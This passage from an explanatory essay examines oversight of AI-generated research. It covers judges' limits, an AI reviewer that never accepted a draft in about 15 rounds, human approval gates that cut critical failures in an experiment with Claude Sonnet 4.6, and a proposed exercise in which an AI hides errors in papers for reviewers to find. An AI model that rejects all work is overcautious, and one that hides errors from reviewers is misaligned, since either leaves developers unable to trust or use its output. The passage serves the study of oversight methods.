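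However, the authors had spent months on the same questions. A developer cannot get judges with that much preparation for every task without losing most of the time that AI was supposed to save. It could have them audit a sample, but only of problems that people can still solve.

The study covers only two papers. The authors knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own methods. A second attempt at one question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, but newer models may do better. The authors also had no good AI paper to judge, so their rejections do not show that they would have recognised one, particularly if it took an approach they had never considered.

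### Stricter reviewers

Suspicion is no substitute for discernment in AI oversight either, as the AI reviewers' record shows. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in about 15 rounds of revision. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this could reflect good judgement or a habit of rejecting everything. A test containing only bad papers cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Rejecting everything is also a worse option for a developer overseeing an AI than for a family that ignores ransom calls, because a developer that rejects all of an AI's work might as well not use it.

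People's confidence in their verdicts is not a reliable guide to which verdicts to trust. Inexperienced readers of AI text and people who researched an AI's wrong answers were both overconfident. Confidence can still be somewhat informative, but a developer would have to measure how informative it is for each task.

Premise 3, that training can only make reviewers stricter, is also false here once somebody has found a cue to teach. After a revealing file name spoils an experiment, a laboratory can tell everyone to check file names. But as with flaws in AI-made faces, the next round of training may remove that mistake and leave others that nobody has described yet.

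### Making the work easier to judge

The best reply to Bowkis and colleagues, which they partly make themselves, is that splitting a hard task can help if each part is easier to judge than the whole, even if experts still disagree about some of the parts. For example, "Is this model safe?" could be split into questions about what each experiment shows. It is unknown whether the parts of alignment research are easier to judge, and somebody still has to combine the answers without treating those that share an assumption as independent evidence.

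They also suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could read properly. A separate agent would then try to predict the original findings from those studies, to test how much information the new studies preserve. Another option is to train agents on tasks that people can judge and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones. But confirming this requires either a good theory of how models generalise or the ability to judge the harder tasks.

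Experimental evidence suggests that a better division of work helps. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 conduct social science studies on four datasets. In 100 runs, AI agents handled everything from the research question to the finished paper. In another 100, the model did only the reasoning, while fixed code prepared the data and calculated the statistics. In these runs, people also had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and publication.

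Critical failures fell from 72 to 16 per cent of runs. The largest drop, from 88 to 16 per cent, was for a little-known population register from Qing-dynasty China. A smaller experiment suggested that the fixed code and the human approvals each contributed to the improvement.

The 16 per cent of runs counted as critical failures cannot include every flawed run, because 35 per cent of the same runs failed the test of whether their method could support a causal claim. Runs that a person stopped before publication may not have been counted. If so, part of the improvement came from withholding bad work, which still helps people who would otherwise have relied on it.

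This experiment does not address the central worry about undetected errors. Three experts decided which runs had failed, so any mistake they missed would have counted as a success.

To measure what reviewers miss, somebody has to know the right answers. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving non-experts work that experts can judge, or using research problems that people solved after the model's training data ended. They also suggest having one team get an AI to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team looks for them with AI help. A developer could use such tests to estimate its reviewers' hit and false-alarm rates, which someone scrolling through a news feed can rarely do. But errors that an AI hides on request may differ from those it makes unintentionally, so reviewers who score well could still miss the unintentional ones.
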